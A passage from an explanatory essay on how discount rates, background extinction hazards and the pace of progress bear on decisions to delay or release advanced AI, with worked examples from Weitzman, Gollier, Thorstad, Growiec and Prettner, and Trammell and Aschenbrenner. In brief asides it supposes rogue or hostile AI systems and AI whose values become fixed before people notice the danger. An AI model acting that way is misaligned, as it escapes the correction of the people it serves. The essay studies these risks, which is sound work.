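In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a seemingly equivalent calculation makes the effective rate rise over time. It converts today's costs into future money instead of converting future benefits into today's money. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $148 at 5 percent. The average is about $76, which is what a constant rate of 4.3 percent would give. Over longer periods, the effective rate approaches 5 percent, the highest possible rate.

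The two methods can give opposite answers about whether to invest. Suppose a project costs $1 now and pays $20 in a century. At Weitzman's average discount factor of 0.187, the payoff is worth $3.75 today, so the project gains $2.75. In future values, investing the dollar elsewhere would return an average of $76, so the project falls about $56 short.

The future-value calculation wrongly treats a dollar in a century as equally useful whichever rate turns out to be right. A high return usually accompanies rapid growth, which makes people richer, so an extra dollar matters less to them. If people save until a dollar spent today and a dollar invested are equally valuable to them, a dollar in a century must be worth 1/148 as much as a dollar today in the 5 percent case and 1/2.72 as much in the 1 percent case.

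At 1 percent, the project pays $17.28 more than the alternative investment, a gain worth $6.36 today. At 5 percent, it pays $128.41 less, a loss worth only $0.87 today. The average of the two is a gain of $2.75, the same as the result from present values.

Gollier and Weitzman published a resolution along these lines in 2010. Once the calculation accounts for how much each dollar is worth to the people who receive it, both methods give an effective rate that declines toward the lowest possible value. Economists still debate the exact conditions, but most accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion. The puzzle matters less for an AI decision measured in well-being, because well-being can't be invested to earn interest as money can.

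### The official rates in Britain and the United States

Britain was the first country to adopt declining rates for official use, in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the government's guide to evaluating public projects. The current guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets a starting rate of 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for growth (an η of 1 times a g of 2 percent). The Treasury calls the sum of the first two components ρ.

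In line with the earlier argument about lives, the Treasury omits the growth term for effects on health and life, and the rate starts at 1.5 percent. The Treasury also asks for a sensitivity test without pure time preference when a project lasts more than 50 years. The table also includes the rates that Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026, which the Treasury can accept or reject.

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
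|---|---|---|---|
| Current standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Current rate for health and life | 1.5% | 1.286% | 1.071% |
| Current test without pure time preference | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% |
| Recommended standard rate | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Recommended rate for "social insurance" | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its column, so a benefit 100 years away is discounted at 3.5 percent for 30 years, 3 percent for the next 45 and 2.5 percent for the last 25. It keeps 5.1 percent of its value, compared with 3.2 percent if the rate never declined. The recommended schedule would raise the share it keeps from 5.1 to 7.8 percent. A health benefit equally far away keeps 28 percent under the current schedule.

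Over the few years of a typical AI delay, the decline in the discount rate makes no difference, but the separate rate for health does. A five-year delay reduces the value of ordinary economic benefits by 16 percent and the value of medical benefits by 7 percent. Freeman and Groom would abolish the health rate and convert health into money before discounting. They note that this change makes little difference if the money value of health grows by 2 percent a year, as the current guidance assumes. Keeping that value fixed would repeat the earlier mistake with lives.

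The review's social insurance rate is for projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparations. A safety measure against a severe but survivable AI disaster would plausibly qualify. The review's advice on "transformational" projects is more relevant to the release decision as a whole. Because such projects may change the economy's growth rate, the review recommends a full welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. The earlier comparison of slow and fast growth led to the same conclusion.

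The United States briefly followed Britain in adopting a declining discount rate. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulations, to set a default rate of 2 percent, declining to 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office rescinded this version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. The office's director also restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal programs (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

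Under the 2003 circular, agencies calculate results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate reflects past returns on government bonds, and the 7 percent rate reflects average pre-tax returns on private capital. Freeman and Groom describe these rates as back in force in June 2026. They say the circular allows declining rates only in sensitivity tests, and that it relies on data from before 1975 but none from after 2003. The reinstated 1992 circular uses 7 percent, as does OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, which explains how the White House's regulatory office totals the costs and savings of deregulation. The separate rates in the Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

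If an American agency proposed a rule requiring AI developers to wait a year, the choice between its official discount rates of 3 and 7 percent could decide the result. In the example with a 30 percent risk and a lasting benefit, the delay would have to cut the risk by 2.1 percentage points to be worthwhile at the lower rate and by 4.9 points at the higher one. The 7 percent rate, like the market returns in the climate dispute, is much better suited to discounting a company's delayed revenue than the survival of later generations.

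### Impatience that declines with distance

A discount rate can also decline because people care much more about today than tomorrow, but hardly distinguish between a day ten years away and the day after it. Psychologists and economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. It can produce the same declining curve as Weitzman's argument, but it affects planning differently. A planner who is uncertain about the rate may revise a plan after learning something, while a hyperbolic planner may abandon it just because the date has come closer.

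The problem can arise even from a compromise. Some of the experts who answered Freeman and Groom's survey wanted to allow pure time preference within the present generation but remove it for later ones. The review tests this with a ρ of 0.5 percent for 30 years and zero afterwards, plus 2 percent for growth. Today's officials would then prefer a project that pays £125 in 50 years (worth £39.58) to one that pays £100 in 40 years (worth £38.67). Thirty years later, their successors would apply the same rule from their own starting date and prefer the £100 project, valuing it at about £78 and the £125 project at about £76, even though neither project had changed.

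For AI, the danger is that a temporary pause never ends. In a footnote, Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation. A decision-maker with declining discount rates might sincerely plan a launch, think "not today" when the date arrived, and do the same on every later date.

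A small example shows how this works. Suppose a release has an immediate expected cost of 10, mostly from the danger, and later benefits worth 30. The decision-maker discounts at 10 percent a year but also multiplies everything that isn't immediate by 0.7. The options look like this:

release today: −10 + 0.7 × 30 = 11

release next year: 0.7 × 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 12.6

Releasing next year looks better than releasing today, and better than releasing the year after, which is worth 11.3. But when next year comes, the decision-maker faces the same numbers and postpones again. The release never happens and the payoff is zero, which is worse than releasing at any time.

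A binding commitment to release next year would secure the 12.6, but a fixed date would be dangerous if tests in the meantime showed that the system was less safe than expected. It would be better to commit to a condition, such as releasing once the estimated risk falls below p*. With a constant ρ and steady safety progress, p* doesn't change as the date approaches, so a decision-maker who wants to lower it at the last moment should be able to point to new evidence. A review date helps if the reviewers have to apply a standard they set in advance, or if the pause ends unless they find a specific reason to extend it. If they can simply choose another date, the review gives them one more chance to postpone.

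Bostrom thinks competition among several developers would probably keep them from postponing release endlessly. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad freedom to choose the release date. Rules for ending a pause therefore matter most for a global pause, which can also last the longest.

He also describes how the same outcome could arise without anyone being inconsistent. The people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few decades. After those decades, their successors would also be healthy and middle-aged, with the same reasons to wait. A commitment by the first group would help the people who would otherwise die waiting, but only if its successors felt bound by it. A review date would do little, because each group would be following its own considered interests.

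Hyperbolic discounting can also make people release too early, which may be the more likely failure for a company with rivals and investors. Suppose an unsafe release would bring an immediate gain of 10 in revenue and prestige, and later expected harm of 13. With the same factor of 0.7, a year in advance the company values the release at 0.7 × 0.9 × (10 − 13), or about −1.9, and plans to hold the system back. On the release date, the value is 10 − 0.7 × 13, or 0.9, so the company goes ahead. In this case, it would help to commit in advance to a safety standard that the company can't lower once the system is ready to sell.

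## Background extinction hazard as a discount rate

Someone who gives future people the same weight as people alive today still has one reason to discount future benefits, because humanity may go extinct before those benefits arrive. Stern set his ρ of 0.1 percent a year for this reason alone, so it is a hazard rate.

At Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 10 percent chance of going extinct within a century. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at the same rate, humanity would have a 99.3 percent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. People have already been farming for about 10,000 years, so Stern's rate looks less believable over that span than over the next century.

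### Estimates of the hazard

The extinction risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is the easiest to put a limit on. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate this limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly hazard λ is constant, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000λ). At a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, that chance is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it is one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

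Only a species that survived can estimate its past extinction risk, so the estimate may be too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however long the stage takes to reach on average. If extinction were common, the species that reached the stage would usually have done so early and would have a short history. The correction becomes large only if the stage takes a long and almost fixed time to reach, which they think implausible.

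None of this covers human-made dangers. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, which by the same method makes only hazards above about 3 percent a year unlikely. Estimates of human-made risk therefore rest mostly on judgment. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes two in *High risk, low reward*. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and in 2008 participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, by contrast, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

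| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Average time left (1/λ) | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, probable upper limit from the genus *Homo* (2019) | 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 0.01% |
| Natural extinction, probable upper limit from *Homo sapiens* (2019) | 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 years | 0.1% |
| Natural extinction, near-certain upper limit (2019) | 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 years | 0.7% |
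| Ng's upper limit | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% |
| Stern (2006) | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| Ord (2020) | about 0.2% | about 500 years | 17% |
| Oxford conference (2008) | 0.23% | 440 years | 20% |
| Death of a person now alive (Bostrom 2026) | 2.5% | 40 years | 92% |

Stern's rate is 14 times the near-certain upper limit on the rate of natural extinction, so almost all of it must come from human-made dangers. Thorstad notes that people who give estimates as high as Ord's attribute most of the risk to dangers such as rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism. A developer who used Ord's figure as the background hazard, and then entered the danger of the release as p, would therefore count some of the same danger twice.

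Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The background hazard of extinction from everything except AI is therefore probably well below 0.2 percent a year, though nobody can say with much confidence how far below. If the British Treasury's 1 percent annual allowance for catastrophic risk referred to extinction, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, so the allowance makes sense only if it covers lesser upheavals that could wipe out a project's benefits.

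### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's 2.5 percent is the annual chance that a person now alive dies, while Stern's 0.1 percent is the annual chance that humanity goes extinct. If a new medicine arrives five years late, about 12 percent of the people now alive will have died by then at Bostrom's rate. But if births replace them, just as many people will be there to use it. Everyone misses out only if humanity has gone extinct in the meantime, which has a 0.5 percent chance at Stern's rate.

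Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the right hazard for several kinds of decision-maker. Write m for a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, M for the yearly chance of extinction and b for the birth rate. For small rates, and with no pure time preference, the discount rates are approximately:

someone who cares only about themselves: m + M

someone who cares equally about all their descendants: m + M − b

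Selfish people don't care whether they die alone or with everyone else, so their discount rate is the sum of the ordinary death rate, m, and the extinction hazard, M. For people who care about their descendants, births offset ordinary deaths. If the population is constant, the birth rate, b, equals m, and only M remains. With m at 2.5 percent a year and M at 0.1 percent, a selfish person discounts at 2.6 percent a year and someone who cares about their descendants discounts at 0.1 percent. In the long run, a planner who adds up the well-being of all generations also discounts at 0.1 percent.

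They also consider the "selfish gene" view, on which people value descendants only as carriers of their genes. A child carries only half of each parent's genes and so only partly replaces a dead parent, which means that some of m remains in the discount rate even when the population is constant. If the population grows faster than M, the expected well-being of all descendants is infinite, and the formula gives no usable answer unless the decision-maker has some further reason to discount.

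### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) illustrates the consequences of counting all future people and expecting almost no background hazard. It begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars, and Bostrom supposes that each could support ten billion people. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

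Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed.

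The same reasoning works at other hazard rates. Suppose the background hazard is the same with or without the new technology. A year's delay then costs at most a year of its benefits, and a one-point cut in extinction risk saves 1 percent of humanity's average time left. The cut is worth a delay of about 870 years at the probable limit for *Homo sapiens*, ten years at Stern's rate and five years at Ord's. Someone who counts only people now alive, with 40 years left on average, would wait about five months for it. (These delays are for a low starting risk. At 30 percent they are about 40 percent longer, because the postponed benefits are themselves less certain.)

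Bostrom already saw in 2003 that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, and his 2026 model works out the consequences.

### Why a dangerous world makes each risk less worth cutting

Many people believe both that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and that the risk this century is very high. Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries of well-being, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent.

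Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of reducing this century's extinction risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but also less future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century of well-being whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent, and even removing it completely is worth only one century.

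Reducing extinction risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the background risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth five years of well-being if the background risk is 20 percent a century, and 50 years if it is 2 percent. Similarly, curing a patient of one disease achieves less if the patient will probably die of another next year.

Thorstad then considers assumptions that might restore the astronomical figure. One is that later centuries are better than earlier ones. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when r is 20 percent and 50 centuries when r is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of that distance, the gains are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Faster growth raises the value of the cut in both cases, but far more when r is low, so a high r reduces that value by an even larger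 factor. Another assumption is that the risk can be cut in every future century at once. When r is 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is still worth only five ninths of a century.

### The time of perils

These results depend on the danger lasting. Ord and others think that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technologies have made the present unusually dangerous, but if people learn to manage them, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

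Thorstad works out what this would mean if the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of well-being:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

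So the reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Going to great lengths to survive makes sense if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high today usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to support such a drop. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while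 the dangers people fear most come from technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although each country would prefer to leave the cost of global safety to others.

For lack of space, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This version of the argument is the most relevant to a release decision, and his doubts about the other versions don't settle whether it is correct.

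In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a one-year pause in science delays the time of perils by a year but doesn't shorten it. The pause improves humanity's odds of survival only if people use the extra year to make the later years safer.

The best reply to Thorstad works even if the time of perils is improbable. Carl Shulman's *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) lists reasons why a surviving civilization could become very safe within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could keep one disaster from reaching everyone, and reliable AI systems could hold off dangerous ones and enforce treaties. Shulman thinks such a state is more likely than not, but even a modest chance of a very low hazard is enough to dominate the average, as with uncertain discount rates.

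Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the hazard stays at 0.2 percent a year, and a 5 percent chance that it soon drops to the *Homo sapiens* limit of 1 in 87,000. The average time left is

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 87,000 = 4,825 years

which is nearly ten times the figure without the chance of safety. About 90 percent of it comes from the unlikely case. Shulman's own guess for the risk in a safe state was far lower, around one in a million per century. With that figure, the average rises to about five million years, and a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of 50,000 years instead of five.

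*Extinction risk and longtermism* considers a 5 or 10 percent chance of lasting safety reasonable but acknowledges that this is a subjective judgment. The post also argues that a constant hazard misdescribes AI, because the arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk, unlike nuclear war, which is a state risk. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case it poses no risk. Treating these possibilities as a constant annual hazard will overstate the long-run chance of extinction.

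A skeptic can fairly say that nobody knows whether the chance of lasting safety is 5 percent or 0.05 percent. One commenter told Shulman that hostile AI systems could keep the risk at 1 to 5 percent a century even if other AI systems were well behaved. The size of the future is therefore very uncertain, but we don't need to resolve that uncertainty to decide on a short delay. Even if the hazard stays at 0.2 percent a year forever, a one-year delay is worthwhile, on a view that counts all generations equally, if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. Thorstad's argument rules out waiting centuries to reduce the risk by one or two percentage points, but it doesn't rule out waiting a year.

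### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their discount rates that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient, because M is part of everyone's rate. This impatience gives them less reason to invest in the distant future, and so less reason to prevent extinction. A rise in the danger could therefore weaken efforts to prevent it, which would raise the danger further.

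The model assumes that the yearly chance of extinction is constant and that people discount only for death and extinction. It also assumes that nothing people do changes M. Their choices depend on what they believe M to be, which may be far from its true value.

For problems unrelated to extinction, a higher extinction hazard does lower the present value of preventing future damage. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth $90 today at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and $37 at 1 percent. A higher hazard can also justify putting off a growing problem. Tannira and Bettencourt show that postponing a loss is worthwhile as long as the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate. By this rule, a clean-up bill that grows by 0.5 percent a year is worth paying now if the hazard is 0.1 percent, but should be put off forever if the hazard is 1 percent.

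When the hazard itself is what people want to reduce, the answer depends on how they reduce it. The table values four safety measures in years of humanity's present well-being, with no pure time preference:

| Safety measure | Value if the hazard is 0.1% a year | Value if the hazard is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a separate, one-off extinction risk of 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Cut the yearly hazard by a tenth, permanently | 111 | 11 |
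| Cut the yearly hazard by a tenth for ten years | 1 | 1 |
| Bring the yearly hazard down to 0.01%, permanently | 9,000 | 9,900 |

The paradox holds for removing a single danger or permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth. Both are worth about a tenth as much in the more dangerous world, because humanity's expected future there is only a tenth as long. The paradox disappears for the ten-year cut, as in Thorstad's result for a single century. It reverses when a measure makes the world safe, because people in the more dangerous world then have slightly more to gain.

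The table applies to a measure that requires a single sacrifice today. If people instead gave up some well-being every year for as long as humanity survived, permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth would be worth a tenth of their well-being at either hazard. At the higher hazard, the cut adds fewer expected years, but people also expect to make the sacrifice for fewer years.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a measure will lower the hazard, they can approve it and lower their discount rate at the same time. This is right for a measure that makes the world safe, but the exception is too broad, because people can be certain that a measure will permanently cut the hazard by a tenth and still value it less when the hazard is high than when it is low.

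Growiec and Prettner also use the paradox to explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes, but this explanation is less convincing. They say that governments act as if M were about zero, and a hazard that people ignore can't make them impatient. Even if people took it seriously, the effect would usually be small. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people's discount rates average about 33 percent a year, and put the usual rate in models of the whole economy at about 5 percent. Adding Ord's 0.2 percentage points to 5 percent lowers the present value of a benefit 50 years away by only a tenth. The effect is strong mainly for people like Stern, who have almost no other reason to discount.

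Growiec and Prettner's model also supports keeping the danger of an AI release out of the discount rate if that danger comes mostly at one time. If everyone knows the date of extinction, M drops out of an individual's discount rate and only m remains. Suppose humanity can expect another 1,000 years after a successful release. Cutting the release risk by a tenth then adds one expected year if the risk is 1 percent, and 30 if it is 30 percent. In this case, people who think the risk is higher have a stronger reason to reduce it.

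## When releasing or delaying AI changes the hazard itself

A hazard can serve as a discount rate because both reduce the weight on future years in the same way. This works only if the hazard is the same whether the AI is released or delayed. If a release would help prevent wars or pandemics, people would face different hazards after release and during a delay, and no single discount rate would fit both.

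Trammell and Aschenbrenner's discount rate, ρ, can include natural extinction risks that nobody can avoid, but they model human-made risk separately because technology and policy affect it. Bostrom also models death rates separately, so he says the discount rate should not reflect the chance of dying before a benefit arrives.

### Counting a hazard twice

The British Treasury's 1.5 percent rate for health and life already contains 1 percent for catastrophic risk, on top of 0.5 percent for pure time preference. Suppose an analyst uses 1.5 percent as ρ and then adds an explicit background hazard of 1 percent a year, without noticing the overlap. Suppose also that the hazard is one of extinction, and that a successful release would remove it and leave the quality of life unchanged. (The Treasury's allowance must cover lesser upheavals too, so this is only an illustration.) With safety progress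 of 10 percent a year, the basic model gives these results, with values in years of present-day well-being:

| Treatment of the 1% hazard | Value of never releasing | Value of a successful release | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hazard, ρ of 0.5% | 67 | 200 | 67% | 8.7% |
| Counted twice | 40 | 67 | 40% | 8.0% |
| Only inside the discount rate | 67 | 67 | 0% | Never release |

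Double counting leaves an imaginary 1 percent hazard in place after the release, which cuts the value of success by two thirds. This badly distorts the choice between releasing now and never releasing, but it hardly affects when to stop waiting, because that depends mostly on how the real 1 percent hazard compares with 10 percent safety progress.

Leaving the hazard only in the discount rate is the worse mistake here, because the analyst would then assume that people face the same danger with or without the release. The analyst would see no benefit in a technology that triples humanity's expected future.

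### Waiting while the background danger continues

The simplest model of a removable hazard looks only at humanity's chance of reaching a safe future. Gan traces the trade-off behind it to Damon Binder (2021) and to Bostrom. Until someone launches the system, humanity faces a constant background extinction hazard λ. Safety work lowers the launch risk as in the basic model, and a successful launch ends the background danger for good. If people launch after T years, the overall chance of success is

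e^(−λT) × (1 − p0 e^(−sT))

Over a short extra wait, safety work adds s × p to the chance that the launch succeeds. But humanity may go extinct before the launch, which costs λ × (1 − p). Waiting stops paying when these are equal:

s × p = λ × (1 − p), so p = λ/(λ+s)

This is the earlier threshold p* with ρ and λ1 both zero. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent, it should launch at about 9 percent.

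If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is 30 years at the lower hazard and eight years at the higher one. At the lower hazard, waiting raises the overall chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, even though humanity has a 3 percent chance of going extinct during the wait. At the higher hazard, waiting raises it only to 84 percent.

Treating a removable hazard as impatience also gives the wrong launch threshold in the model. With a starting hazard of 0.1 percent and no change in quality of life, adding one percentage point to ρ lowers the threshold slightly, from 0.99 to 0.90 percent. Adding that point to the removable hazard instead raises the threshold to 9.9 percent. Both changes reduce the value of the status quo by the same amount, but launching removes the hazard and leaves ρ unchanged.

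In this model, launching eventually is always better than never launching, however dangerous the system is, because a constant background hazard would kill everyone sooner or later. That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else can lower the hazard. Shulman's list of ways to make civilization safe included several, such as cheap disease detection, that may not need superintelligence. The model also assumes that a launch removes all the danger. If a launch removed only half of a 0.1 percent hazard, and quality of life stayed the same, the threshold would be 0.5 percent.

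### Why a threatened actor accepts more risk

A government may fear its own destruction in a war that humanity would survive. If it puts the yearly hazard to itself at 1 percent and the hazard to humanity is 0.1 percent, it will launch once the risk from launching falls to 9 percent, though humanity would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 1 percent. Launching those 22 years too early lowers humanity's chance of a safe future, measured from the date of the government's launch, from about 97 to 91 percent. Individuals also have an incentive to launch too early, since the formula gives a threshold of 20 percent at the 2.5 percent death rate of people now alive.

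Sharing a safety technique can lead a government to launch sooner, but in this model the launch is still safer. If a new technique cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent, a government that would have waited launches at once. Without the technique, the same government would have launched about three years later, at 9 percent. Sharing would do harm only if those three years could have changed something else, for example by giving governments time to agree on a stricter limit.

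### Time spent in a dangerous state

The background hazard may also change as technology advances. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the cumulative hazard from a state risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology.

Suppose that people must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years at the current pace of technology, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 4.9 percent. If technology stopped advancing, the stage would never end and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

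Returning the world to an earlier state wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns it to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

Faster progress can help only if a safer stage exists, which Thorstad doubted. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because of Aschenbrenner's argument that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. In their model, advanced technology is always more dangerous if nobody acts, but society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, so the hazard rises and then falls.

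The yearly hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival only if η is above 1. When η is exactly 1, well-being has no ceiling, and extra consumption stays attractive enough that society reduces the danger too slowly. The yearly hazard still approaches zero, but its sum over the years grows without limit.

They illustrate this with a ρ of 2 percent, an η of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today. In this example, the hazard rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

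This gain is small compared with the AI risks that people debate. If releasing a system produced the ten-year advance, any one-off chance of catastrophe above about 1.1 percent would outweigh the gain in survival. Postponing the advance by a year slightly raises the chance of survival in this example, because the hazard during that year is about 0.10 percent instead of 0.12 percent and technology then rejoins the same path. A delay lowers the chance of survival only if it also holds back later technology. Setting all technology back by a year would lower it by a little under 0.1 percentage points.

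Because the advance raises the hazard at first and lowers it only later, a person who cares about survival but discounts heavily may prefer slower progress, while a patient person prefers faster progress. In this model, both a permanent increase in wealth and greater patience (a lower ρ) make society spend more on safety.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The effect of speed on transition risk, such as the danger of a release or an experiment, depends on how strongly the yearly hazard changes with the pace of progress.

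If doubling the pace of AI progress doubles the yearly hazard, people face twice the danger for half as long, and the total risk stays the same. Jones assumes this in models of AI risk. But if doubling the pace quadruples the hazard, the total risk doubles. This could happen if developers have less time to learn from one system before they build the next. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, the hazard is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ. Without any policy response, faster progress raises cumulative transition risk when ζ is above 1 and lowers it when ζ is below 1.

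State and transition risk can pull in opposite directions. Take a stage that lasts 20 years at today's pace, with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year and a total transition hazard of 0.01. With a ζ of 2, the cumulative hazards are as follows (these are round numbers for illustration):

| Pace of progress | State hazard | Transition hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
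| Today's | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Twice today's | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Four times today's | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

In this example, doubling the pace is safest, and going faster than that adds more transition risk than the state risk it removes. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), apparently from that version, adds that the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. But a positive rate could still be lower than the current one. If today's transition hazard were 0.16 instead of 0.01, the safest pace in the example would be half of today's.

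A good policy response makes faster progress less dangerous. With more risky experiments under way, society has more reason to pay for safety, and some protections cover every experiment at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works however many laboratories are active, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Once society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model if

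ζ < 1 + β/(η − 1)

where β measures how strongly the hazard falls when people give up consumption. With both β and η at 2, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 3. They acknowledge that their equation exaggerates how much protection experiments can share, so the direction of this effect is more believable than its size.

### Whether policy would respond

The case for speed assumes that all technology accelerates together. If dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures don't, faster progress can be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is proportional to technology and safety improves at a fixed pace. The chance of survival is about 14 percent if technology grows with the square root of time, but zero if it grows with time to the power 1.5, because the hazard then falls too slowly.

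A frontier AI release could shift this balance in either direction. It might speed up vaccine research or the design of pathogens, and it might speed up AI development itself before anyone knows how to control the results. The ten-year advance in the simulation is therefore of little use for assessing a particular release until someone has judged which technologies that release would accelerate.

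Society may also fail to spend on protection even when it can afford to. Growiec and Prettner warn that a lack of coordination could prevent this spending, and that protective measures may never come if an AI's values become fixed before people notice the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, firms race to build it once the market exceeds a critical size, even when success has a negative expected value for them.

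Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse their result, but argue that it must be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growing rich sooner. Such a failure seems plausible. They cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think the world gave up much more than that because regulation also costs money.

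They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner. Delaying one dangerous system may be the kind of safety measure the model relies on. A delay that slows progress everywhere is harder to defend on these grounds. Delaying a very general AI system could both act as a safety measure and slow progress broadly.

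### When the danger is already running

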